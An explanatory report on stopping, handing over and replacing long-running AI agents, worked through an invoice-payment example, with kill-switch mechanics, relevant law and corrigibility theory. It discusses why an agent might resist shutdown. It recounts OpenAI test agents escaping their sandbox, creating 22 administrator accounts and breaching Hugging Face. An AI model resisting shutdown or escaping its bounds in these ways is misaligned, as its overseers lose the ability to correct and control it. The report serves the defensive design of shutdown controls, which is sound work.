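# Shutting down, handing over and replacing long-running AI agents

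## What it means to stop or replace a long-running agent

A long-running agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work on a single task for hours, days or weeks. The model runs only when it is responding to a request. An ordinary program called the harness sends it those requests one after another, carries out the actions the model chooses and stores the progress. Few of these jobs finish without interruption. A server restarts, the budget runs out, an operator spots a mistake and wants to halt everything, or the company that makes the model withdraws it in favour of a newer one. People call all of these "stopping the agent", but each stops something different.

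Suppose a company gives an agent 900 supplier invoices to check and pay over 30 days. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. If they match, it pays. If they don't, it writes to the supplier and waits for a reply, and this waiting takes up much of the month. Google's tutorial *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) lists invoice disputes among the jobs that stall for days until a vendor replies. Suppose the interruption comes at the end of day 12, with 340 invoices paid, 20 in dispute and 540 untouched.

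### The parts of the agent

| Part | In the invoice case | When the running process ends |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced, on the provider's servers | Nothing happens to them |
| Conversation context | The text that goes to the model with each request: instructions, recent invoices, tool results | It disappears unless the harness logged it |
| Harness | The program that calls the model and runs its tools | It stops, and a fresh copy can start from the same code |
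| Files | A status sheet for the 900 invoices, downloaded scans | They last on durable storage and vanish with a throwaway machine |
| Running processes | A script halfway through matching 200 invoices with orders | They die |
| Subagents | Helper agents that each read one batch of scans | Some platforms end them, others keep them |
| Credentials | Keys to the bank, the ledger and the company mailbox | They work until they expire or somebody revokes them |
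| Scheduled wake-ups | A payment run every night, a weekly reminder to silent suppliers | They may start the agent again |
| External effects | Money sent, emails delivered | They stand |

The weights are the part least specific to this agent, although they are what most people picture when they think of "the AI". The provider uses the same weights to serve other customers at the same time. This is the invoice agent because of everything else in the table.

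What survives when an agent stops depends largely on where the engineers stored it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which explains how the company built its hosting service for agents, describes a first design that kept everything in one container, a sealed-off software environment on a server. If the container failed, the run ended (*The evolution of agentic surfaces*, Anthropic) and the record of the work was lost. The engineers then moved the log of events out of the container and separated the harness from the place where the model's code runs. Now a new harness can fetch the log after a crash and continue from the last event.

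The log also differs from the context. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long job the harness trims old material or has the model summarise it. By day 12, the invoices from day 2 have probably dropped out of the context even without a shutdown, and their details are recoverable only if the harness stored them elsewhere.

*Long-running agents*, the internet company Cloudflare's guide to its own agent platform, lists what survives a restart: saved state, database tables, schedules and checkpoints (saved copies of chosen parts of the agent's state, from which work can resume). Variables in memory, timers and open network requests are lost. The open requests are the biggest worry in the invoice case, because if the process dies after the agent sends a payment instruction but before the bank's confirmation arrives, the payment may have gone through without appearing in the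 agent's records.

How closely subagents are tied to their parent varies by platform. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each subagent has its own context and permissions but runs within a single session. Cloudflare's subagents have their own storage and schedules, and can work while the parent sleeps. An operator who has learnt on Claude Code that subagents stop when their parent stops could be badly wrong to assume the same on Cloudflare.

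Wake-ups vary just as much. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the simplest kind of scheduled task is tied to a session. These tasks stop firing when the user closes the terminal, and most unexpired ones come back when the user resumes the session. Recurring tasks of this kind expire after seven days, so a nightly payment run set up on day 1 would lapse in the second week unless somebody renewed it. Tasks scheduled in the cloud run independently of any session, so they would keep waking an agent that its operator believed was off.

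None of these mechanisms can undo an agent's external effects. If an agent sends a wire transfer or an instant payment and is then restored to an earlier state, the payment still stands. The company can ask for the money back, but the receiving institution has no obligation to return it (Atlanta Fed, 2023).

### Five operations

A pause halts the work and keeps everything in place so that the same agent can carry on, but it may not stop everything the agent started. Anthropic's *Session operations*, part of the manual for its hosted agents, describes how an operator can interrupt a session, which then becomes "idle". The interrupt does not end a workflow that the session started, so the workflow can still be open while the session is idle. Anthropic instructs operators to send a message asking the agent to stop its runs, or to wait until they finish. During a pause, suppliers still answer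 emails and due dates pass.

In a restart, the process ends and a new one takes up the same task with the same model, using whatever state survived. The new process may repeat a step. Anthropic documents a small example in Claude Code. When a user moves a session from the terminal to the background without waiting for a command to finish, the program stops the command. The background session has no record that the command started, so the model may run it again. Rerunning a test suite takes a few extra minutes, but if the command uploads payments for 30 suppliers to the bank, the company may pay them twice.

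Final shutdown means that nobody will resume the run, and ending the process is the easiest step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) leaves retirement out of its guidance on agents and lists it as future work. According to the document, retirement includes exporting or deleting data, revoking credentials, terminating subagents and background tasks, releasing cloud resources and preserving evidence for an audit. These steps can conflict if taken in the wrong order. On Anthropic's platform, archiving a session keeps its history and blocks new events. Deleting a session destroys its history and the files it produced, but leaves the credential vault and the separate memory stores unchanged. An operator who deleted the invoice agent's session could therefore lose the record of what it paid while the key that lets an agent pay remained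 in the vault.

A handoff passes unfinished work to another agent, the successor, which starts with its own context and gets little beyond what its predecessor wrote down. Saboo and Dong describe a simple case, in which one agent guides a new employee through two weeks of paperwork and has a second agent create the email accounts. Both read the current step from a shared record, so neither has to work it out from old messages. The 20 disputed invoices would be harder to pass on, since each has a history of emails and half-made promises. The two agents could also both pay the same invoice unless they have separate access to the bank or the first loses its access at a clear moment.

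Replacement changes the model or the harness while the job keeps its name, files, wake-ups and credentials. The supplier sees no apparent change. Some platforms make replacement awkward. Anthropic fixes the model for the life of a session, so switching to a newer one means opening a new session, and the replacement becomes a handoff. A harness also contains its builders' guesses about what the model does badly, which may not hold for its replacement. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as its context filled, so they added resets to the harness to prevent it. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have the habit, and the resets became "dead weight". They did little harm, but a leftover that suppressed a needed check on payments would do more.

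### What "turning off the AI" can mean

Stopping an agent can mean ending one run, such as one agent's work on a batch of 900 invoices. It can also mean ending a fleet, such as every agent in a company's finance department. Killing every running process won't stop a fleet if some of its agents are asleep. Cloudflare describes its agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes". They sleep until a message, an email or an alarm wakes them. In Cloudflare's cost comparison, 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time amount to about 100 active at any moment. An operator who ended every running process would stop only those 100, and the other 9,900 would still wake up later. To stop the fleet, the operator has to cut off something that all the agents need, such as the wake-up service, the credentials or access to the model.

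The phrase can also mean ending a model's availability. A provider announces that it will withdraw a model (deprecation), and on a later date the model stops answering requests (retirement). Retirement affects every customer at once, so it is poorly suited to stopping a single agent. It also leaves the invoice agent's files, keys and schedules in place. On the night after retirement, the harness still starts on schedule and sends its request, but it gets an error, and 20 suppliers remain without a reply. Retirement does not necessarily mean the weights have been deleted, since the provider can keep them in storage.

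Claims that AI systems "resist being turned off" can refer to different behaviors. An agent that skips over a message ending its current session is doing something much narrower than one that tries to keep its model from being replaced.

### Corrigibility, and why an agent might not want to stop

So far the agent has been a passive object, and a stop has failed only because somebody forgot a part. But the agent also acts, and its actions can make a stop easier or harder. The standard word for the good case is corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set at least four conditions:

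1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

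For the invoice agent, the first condition means that it stops when the finance manager tells it to, and ideally mentions the payment batch that is half sent. Under the second, it does not describe the disputes as nearly settled to keep running for another week. Under the third, if it notices that the stop command no longer reaches the payment script, it fixes the connection or reports the fault. The fourth is the hardest to meet on a month-long job. Soares and colleagues say that a corrigible agent may create new agents only if they are corrigible too. An agent that delegates and schedules work all day keeps adding helpers and jobs that somebody will later have to stop. It could halt as soon as anyone asked and still fail this condition, without any motive to resist, because a helper it set up on day 3 has its own bank credentials and its own timer and can keep running.

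The other worry is that the agent may have a motive to resist being stopped. At the end of day 12 it has 560 invoices to go. If the company stops it, it pays none of them, and if it carries on, it can pay most or all. An agent that picks whichever action leads to the most paid invoices therefore has a reason to prevent the stop, even if it has no fear of death. Soares and colleagues argue that the same is true of almost any goal, because an agent that maximises a goal can usually achieve more of it by continuing to operate. Later work has developed this idea into theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that continuing to operate serves many goals but denies that resistance follows. An agent can have several goals at once, and one of them may be respect for what people want, in which case a request to stop weighs against carrying on. Whether the agent resists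 then depends on which goals it has and how strongly each counts, and the general argument doesn't specify either. This objection seems right, but it doesn't rule out that the agent has a reason to resist, and experiments are needed to find out whether real models act on such a reason.

### Four views of a safe shutdown

People who work on the problem disagree about where safety should come from, though many would accept more than one of the following answers.

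The first view is that people must be able to stop an agent from outside, whatever the agent does. Casper and Mindermann find this view in government frameworks and in the policies of developers such as OpenAI and Huawei. The second is that nobody should lose much when an agent is interrupted. Cloudflare, Saboo and Dong, and Anthropic's engineers follow this view in practice more than they argue for it. The third is that an agent should have no incentive to resist being stopped. Soares and colleagues are an early source of this view, and Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad examines, pursue it by training agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. The fourth is that a developer should give notice before replacing a model and preserve it afterwards, which Anthropic has adopted in part for its own models.

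## First view: the stop must not depend on the agent

Suppose the finance manager tells the invoice agent to stop paying suppliers, and the payments continue. The harness may have hung, or it may have trimmed the message from the context before the model read it. A supplier's email may have contained planted instructions to ignore such messages. Or the agent may have weighed the message against its 560 unfinished invoices and carried on. The manager can't tell these causes apart in the first few minutes, and shouldn't have to while money is leaving the account.

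The strongest argument for the first view is that a forced stop does not depend on the agent's cooperation. A manager's message telling an agent to stop is a request, which the agent can obey, delay or ignore. A forced stop ends the agent's processes or its access from outside, so it works the same way whether the agent has crashed, been hijacked or refused to stop. It is also easier to test, because engineers can kill a process a thousand times and count the failures. A thousand obedient responses in a laboratory are weaker evidence of what a model will do on day 12 of a real job.

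*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), also offers theoretical support for this view. It cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot encode the rule "never disobey a shutdown command", because the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Their remedy is to rank the stop command above every other objective. Even this works only if infrastructure outside the agent can bring things to a safe state, in which nobody needs the agent to do anything more.

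The Singapore Consensus (Casper, Mindermann, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) makes interruptibility one of its ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. Developers should therefore build those controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, the cycle in which the model reads, decides and calls a tool. In a case study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, Singapore's government similarly recommends running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent cannot access.

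The principle also asks for graduated steps. For the invoice agent they might look like this:

- Throttling: the agent may make five payments an hour.
- Pausing: it starts nothing new and keeps its place.
- Isolation: it keeps running but loses the bank and the mailbox.
- Termination: its processes end.

An operator can also redirect the agent without stopping it, for instance by telling it to leave one supplier alone. The smaller steps matter because a person whose only option is to shut everything down will tend to wait until the evidence is overwhelming. Bengio and colleagues ask the organisation that deploys the agent to decide in advance how serious an anomaly must be to trigger an intervention. Whoever controls the agent's environment is then responsible for reversing the effects of the agent's actions where necessary, though it may be impossible to reverse a completed bank transfer.

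The guidance has a large gap because its controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that work exactly as built while pursuing the wrong goal. Yet one reason it gives for interruptibility is that a capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals.

### How to stop an agent from outside

Most of the tools are older than language models. Engineers developed them for ordinary programs that hang, crash or lose their network connection.

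The most basic method is a termination signal followed by a forced kill. On Unix-type systems, which include most servers, a supervising program first sends the process a termination signal, which the harness can catch. A well-built harness then makes no further model calls, finishes or cancels the current tool call, saves its progress and exits. The supervisor allows a limited time for this, called the grace period. If the process is still running when the grace period ends, the supervisor sends a kill signal, which no program can catch or ignore, and the operating system removes the process. Both signals go to the harness, and the model's context includes the termination signal only if the harness adds a message about it.

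Killing a process does not automatically kill the processes it started. The script that was matching 200 invoices with their orders could keep running after its parent process is killed. Running the whole agent in one container and ending the container solves this on a single machine, but does not stop helpers on other machines.

#### Leases

A kill signal also works only if it reaches the agent. If the connection to the agent's machine fails, the agent keeps making payments even after the operator presses the button. A lease avoids this problem by giving the agent temporary permission, which expires unless somebody keeps renewing it.

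Suppose the company routes every payment through its own gateway, a small program between the agent and the bank. A separate program, the controller, grants the agent a 10-minute lease. The harness requests a renewal every 2 minutes, and each renewal resets the lease to 10 minutes. The gateway checks that the lease is valid before passing on a payment. To stop the agent, the operator sets the controller to refuse renewals.

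Suppose the last renewal is at 14:00, so the lease runs until 14:10. If the operator blocks renewals one second later, the agent can keep making payments for almost 10 more minutes. If the operator blocks them just before the renewal due at 14:02, it can do so for about 8 minutes. Either way, its authority ends at most 10 minutes after renewals stop, even if nobody can reach the machine.

With the same numbers, a controller outage of under 8 minutes doesn't stop the agent, provided the harness retries every few seconds after a failed renewal. Even in the worst case, where the controller crashes just before 14:02, the lease still has 8 minutes left. If the harness instead waits for the next two-minute mark to retry, it fails at 14:02, 14:04, 14:06 and 14:08, and its next attempt comes at 14:10, just as the lease runs out. An outage of little more than 6 minutes could then stop the agent.

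A lease of L minutes, renewed every R minutes, stops an agent within L minutes and tolerates controller outages shorter than L − R minutes. A one-minute lease renewed every 10 seconds stops the agent much sooner, but a 50-second outage can halt the work. In a large fleet on the 10-minute lease, with renewals spread evenly, a 9-minute outage would stop about half the agents.

A lease limits how long an agent can act, but the agent can still do damage in that time. The invoice agent could upload 30 payments in the first second of its last 10 minutes, so the gateway also needs a cap on how much money can leave under one lease. The gateway has to check the lease itself, because a frozen or faulty harness can miss the expiry.

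#### Fencing tokens

Suppose the invoice agent's machine freezes halfway through a payment. Its lease expires, and the controller starts a replacement on another machine. Then the first machine unfreezes, and the original agent continues from where it stopped. It has no record that it has lost the job, so both agents are now paying the same suppliers.

A fencing token is a number that identifies the current holder of a job and goes up with every new grant. The frozen worker has number 41 and the replacement has number 42. Each attaches its number to every payment request. When the controller issues 42, it informs the gateway, which from then on rejects any request with a lower number, so no more requests from the frozen worker can reach the bank. If the gateway received the new number only with the replacement's first payment request, the frozen worker could still make a payment before that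 request arrived.

The operator can use the same trick to stop the agent by raising the number to 43 and giving it to nobody, which makes every existing worker stale. But fencing protects only the systems that check the number. An ordinary mail server won't, so emails also need to go through a gateway if the company wants to prevent a stale agent from promising a supplier money.

#### Credentials

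Revoking a credential means getting the bank, the ledger or the mail provider to stop accepting it. Deleting the agent's copy is not enough, because a subagent or a log file may hold another. The operator first lists the agent's keys, including any it passed to helpers, and revokes each one with the service that issued it. The operator then ends any open sessions, since some services exchange a key for a temporary pass that keeps working after the key is revoked. Finally, the operator tries the old credentials to confirm that they fail.

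Revoking an agent's keys works even if the operator can't find the machine the agent is running on. It works badly if 40 agents share one key, because cutting off one also cuts off the other 39. It also misses keys that nobody knows about, which may well exist if the agent can create accounts.

#### Stopping a fleet in the right order

Many systems have a supervisor whose job is to keep a fixed number of workers running. If it should maintain 50 and an operator kills all 50, the supervisor finds none running and starts 50 more. Wake-up timers and message queues can bring agents back in the same way. For an emergency stop of a whole fleet, a sensible order is:

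1. Turn off the scheduler, the wake-ups, the queues and the supervisor that replaces dead workers.
2. Refuse lease renewals and raise the fencing number at every gateway.
3. Revoke the credentials.
4. Send the termination signal, wait out the grace period and kill whatever is left.
5. Watch for new processes until the longest lease has expired and the next scheduled wake-up time has passed.

In a planned shutdown, the operator would cut off access last, so the agents could still cancel or complete a half-sent batch. In an emergency, the operator may not trust them to do that.

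### From the escalator to the agent

A stop mechanism is of little use if nobody triggers it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Perez uses the case to argue that stopping is an institutional practice as much as a technical one. It requires a working device, somebody with the authority to use it, a rule about what evidence is enough to justify a stop, and a decision about whose knowledge counts.

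He distinguishes four kinds of interruption, from easiest to hardest. Stopping an escalator is simple because the danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is usually safe. A chemical plant must be shut down in sequence, because an abrupt stop can cause the release that the operators are trying to prevent. A railway needs a networked stop because halting one train affects the others. Control of distributed AI agents is split among the model's developer, the cloud company, the deployer and the users, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another. These agents, unlike trains, may also act against the stop.

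Throttling the invoice agent's payments is nearly as safe as stopping an escalator, but stopping the agent when a batch is half sent takes as much care as shutting down a plant.

Perez took some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, to see how often anybody stops an AI system that is causing harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded the cases independently under a protocol he had fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element for deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores was mostly legal or institutional, in that somebody could have intervened but nobody had clear authority. For physical harms and agents, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop.

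The database contains only harms that somebody reported, so the 80% is not the failure rate of kill switches. An agent that an operator halted before it did any damage would probably never appear in the database, and many of the cases involve no running agent. The finding about what was missing is more useful here, because it suggests that a company deploying agents should check its mechanisms before its lines of authority. Perez also found that stops became more likely as systems became more autonomous, which is mildly encouraging.

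### What the law requires

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding duties to be able to stop a system. None fully specifies how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve or when the system may start again. He also finds that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. Bengio and colleagues give a more reassuring account, reporting that developers agree that agents must not interfere with their own shutdown. Both findings can be true, because a company can forbid its agents to interfere with a shutdown without committing itself to shutting them down.

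Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents a risk. According to Perez, the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence is needed or under what conditions work may resume. An agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so its owner would have no duty under Article 14.

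In the United States, the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is still a bill. It would apply to AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at market prices, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Those companies would have to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from producing output;
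- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. When it writes the detailed rules, the department would have to consider graduated measures, from throttling to shutdown, and the option of moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

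After such an incident, the department could order a company to use any of these powers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. As of 30 November 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

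In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that kill-switch proposals leave it unclear who activates the switch, what it shuts off and when that is justified. This bill answers the first two questions reasonably well, but its answer to the third is loose. One of the triggers is a "loss-of-control scenario", which covers any case outside testing in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include a coding agent that cheats on a minor task. The order would have to be proportionate, but the department would decide what counted as proportionate.

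A broad order can stop a lot of harmless work. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't restore full access until 1 July. A customer with an agent midway through a month-long job on Fable 5 would have lost the model for more than two weeks because of a concern unrelated to the job.

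### The stop decisions of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to solve their test tasks. Readers can follow the stop decisions one by one in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
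| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 5–6 July | Engineers rebuilt the service | OpenAI added restrictions |
| 7 July | The restrictions were in place | The cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI made no stop, as it had not yet detected this |
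| 19 July | A new alert came at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in | It blocked the evaluation from starting at all and cut the test environment's network access |
| 23–29 July | Staff traced the remaining uses of the research model that had done most of the damage | OpenAI shut down the model family, halted the model's training and use, and shut down one last overlooked version on 29 July |

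The agents' behaviour supports the first view. Nobody could have relied on them to stay within bounds, and a series of external measures finally ended the activity. But on 27 June the evaluation was still an ordinary job that staff could have halted. The mistake was to judge that a halt was unnecessary. Responders had the alert, but as late as 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the communication between agents was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission a month before the alert.

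It is hard to know whether a halt on 27 June would have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI might have restarted the evaluation a few days later, as it did on 7 July. The company accepts only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The partial stop of 5 July is perhaps the more instructive decision. OpenAI revoked the credentials and fixed the faults it had found, then let the same kind of work restart two days later. The agents were back on the internet the next day. The company had treated the problem as a compromised service, but the agents' behaviour was also a problem. Its new response plan is meant to specify who may pause or terminate such activity, who must approve a restart, and which levels of severity trigger escalation.

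The final shutdown was also slow. Responders took five and a half hours after the alert to halt the first runs, and ten days to find the last version of the model. They also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created for themselves. An operator who revoked only the credentials on the company's own list would have missed all of these accounts.

The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The break-in began inside a test, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal use only. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached other companies' computers, but the bill's text is unclear on this point.

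### Cutting the power, and having more than one switch

People who doubt software controls often propose cutting the power instead. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether American authorities could stop an escaped AI system this way. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

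They list six increasingly drastic measures, the last of which is a power cut. Developers first rely on monitoring, then disconnect the system from the network and revoke its credentials, then shut down the model. After that, the data center's operator can close the facility, or the authorities can compel network companies to disconnect it. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise measure. Each measure can fail in a different way. Shutting down the model, for example, doesn't affect copies on hardware the developer doesn't control.

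Power cuts have several weaknesses. Officials first have to find the right building, and running a model takes much less computing than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. Data centers also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Officials' legal authority to cut the power is uncertain, and if the companies won't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. An agent that can copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can issue an order would escape. Colgan and colleagues still see some use for a power cut against a moderately dangerous system on known hardware, but only as a weak backstop.

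The usual reply is that stopping an agent should not depend on a single switch. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where somebody could do so, emergency powers over the infrastructure, and plans for when a stop fails. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about security controls, which it now wants to overlap and work independently of one another. The July incident offers some support for this, because Hugging Face's own defenders detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

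For the invoice agent, the model's provider could suspend the company's account, the cloud host could end the container, the company's own gateway could refuse payments, and the bank could freeze the account. If each of these failed one time in ten and the failures were independent, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. But if the same administrator password controlled all four, one theft could disable them all. This is a realistic worry, since Axios reported that the secrets OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could cause several failures at once, such as by feeding false logs to the people who would otherwise order the stop. The switches therefore need separate credentials, and preferably separate owners with their own sources of information.

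More switches also mean more mistaken stops. If each of the four parties wrongly halted the agent once a year, the company would face four needless interruptions. It could tolerate that if each one delayed the work by a few minutes, but not if each one destroyed twelve days of work.

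## Second view: interruption should cost little

On day 12 the finance manager notices that the invoice agent has paid one supplier three times in a morning. The payments may be legitimate, since the supplier could have sent three invoices. If they aren't, stopping the agent would limit the damage. But if stopping it means redoing twelve days of work, the manager will probably investigate first while the agent keeps making payments.

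Suppose a real fault would cost the company $300,000 and a stop costs $30,000 in lost work. Stopping then makes sense only if the manager thinks a fault is at least 10% likely. If a stop costs $300, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the manager can stop the agent on a slight suspicion. People who hold the second view want stops to be that cheap. They can also argue that an agent gains little by preventing a stop if it can pick up at the same invoice an hour later.

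### Software that can only crash

The idea is older than AI agents. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed building internet services that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. They reasoned that no system can avoid crashes altogether, so engineers need good recovery code anyway, and an orderly shutdown is a second procedure to write, test and maintain. In a casual comparison, the orderly procedure was also slower. A Red Hat Linux machine took 104 seconds to shut down and restart cleanly but 75 seconds to come back from a crash, and Windows XP took 61 and 48 seconds respectively. Neither system lost important data.

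In this design, the off switch is outside each component and runs none of the component's code, which supporters of the first view also want. The second view adds that the program's builders must prepare it to lose power at any moment. They keep all important lasting data in dedicated stores and limit how long components wait for one another. Each request carries the information a fresh copy needs to continue it, including whether it is safe to repeat. The recovery code becomes more reliable because it runs at every start, not just in rare emergencies.

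When recovery is fast, a restart requires less evidence of a fault. Candea and Fox argue that a supervising program may restart a component it only suspects is faulty, because leaving a faulty component running can do more harm than restarting a healthy one. The same reasoning applies to the manager's $300 case.

Candea and Fox had in mind services that handle many short requests inside one data center with one owner. The invoice agent has a single month-long job and deals with a bank and hundreds of suppliers that its owner doesn't control. A program designed to recover from every crash will also recover from a deliberate kill. To make a stop last, the operator needs to leave a lasting "stopped" mark in the store, and the recovery code needs to check for it before doing anything else.

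### Saving a consistent state

Saving an agent's state is fairly simple if the agent is a single program. But if it exchanges messages with helpers, and their states are saved at slightly different moments, the saved copies can contradict each other.

Suppose the main agent holds the only approval for a $40,000 payment and passes it to a helper. If the harness copies the main agent's state just before the approval leaves and the message queue just after, the saved state contains two approvals. If it copies the queue before the approval leaves and the main agent after, the saved state contains none. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) makes the same point with a token that two processes pass back and forth. It compares the task to that of several photographers who have to piece together a picture of a sky full of migrating birds and can't stop the birds from moving.

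Their solution needs neither a shared clock nor a halt in the work:

1. One process records its own state. It then sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels before it sends any further message.
2. When another process receives its first marker, it records its own state, records the channel that brought the marker as empty, and sends markers of its own.
3. For each of its other incoming channels, it records the messages that arrive after it saved its state and before that channel's marker.

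Every message that left before its sender's snapshot then appears exactly once, either in the receiver's saved state or in the record of the channel. The combined snapshot may not match the system's state at any single instant, but it contains one approval. The method requires channels to deliver messages in order and without loss, and every participant to follow the rules. A bank won't take part, so even a perfect snapshot of the agent and its helpers leaves out the payments.

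#### Draining

Most agent systems use a simpler method and save only when nothing is in progress. Engineers call this draining. The agent takes on no new work, finishes what it has started, records the results and stops. The invoice agent would not start invoice 361. It would wait for the bank to confirm the current batch, then record the confirmation.

*TenonAgent* (2026) describes a strict rule for releasing sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents run commands and edit files. The system releases a sandbox only after the current action and every process it started have ended and their outcomes have been recorded. If the task needs a server running in the background, the system keeps the sandbox because it could not rebuild that server from saved files.

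A drain takes as long as the slowest action. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, never interrupts a tool call to save, so a ten-minute command delays the next checkpoint until it finishes, according to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*. An operator facing an emergency can't always wait that long. Draining is worth doing when the grace period allows, but the agent's records have to make sense even if the agent is killed halfway through a payment.

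### Recording an action before taking it

Databases have long dealt with this problem by means of a write-ahead log, a file in which the program records each change before making it. The invoice agent could use one as follows:

1. Write "about to pay invoice 341, $2,400" to durable storage.
2. Send the payment instruction to the bank.
3. Write "invoice 341 paid" when the bank confirms.

After a crash, the harness reads the log. If it finds no entry for invoice 341, the agent never sent the payment. If it finds both the entry written before sending and the one written after, the payment went through. If it finds only the first, the agent may have crashed just before or just after sending, so the harness has to check with the bank. Without the first entry, the harness would have no reason to check and might pay again.

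Inside a database, the program can settle the uncertain case itself. Candea and Fox praise the original design of Postgres, which kept all its data in a single log that it only added to. It recovered in practically no time by marking unfinished changes as void. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) proves a similar property for a system that manages agents: after a restart, its state never contains only part of an update that should happen all at once. The proof covers the system's own committed records but not the bank's.

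#### Idempotency keys

An idempotent step has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but sending $2,400 is not, because each repeat sends another $2,400. An idempotency key makes the payment safe to repeat. The agent attaches a unique label to the request, such as "invoice-341-payment", and the bank stores the label with the result. If the same label arrives again, the bank returns the stored result and sends no money. After a crash, the harness can then repeat any payment that may or may not have gone through.

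The key has to stay the same across attempts. A harness that generates a random key for each attempt gets no protection, so it should derive the key from the invoice or save it in the log before sending. Amazon Web Services tells developers to make every step idempotent before adding checkpoints, and its *Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* warns that recovery without idempotency can duplicate side effects or corrupt data. LangChain's *Durable execution*, part of the manual for the agent framework LangGraph, likewise recommends using keys or checking for an existing result.

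An ordinary program that repeats a payment sends the same request, but an agent that plans the payment again may word the reference differently or combine two invoices. The harness may then derive a new key, and the bank would process the request as a new payment. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes logging every irreversible tool call and having a small language model compare new calls with the log after a restore. If a new call has the same intent as an old one, the system returns the recorded response without repeating the action. If it differs in something that matters, such as the recipient, the system blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the work. This catches duplicates that a key would miss, but it relies on a model to judge whether two payments are the same. For large sums, a simple rule that each invoice number can be paid only once seems safer.

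#### Sagas

Sometimes the agent has to undo finished steps. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, considered database transactions that run so long that they hold up shorter ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, which they called a saga. The database guarantees that either all the small transactions succeed or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

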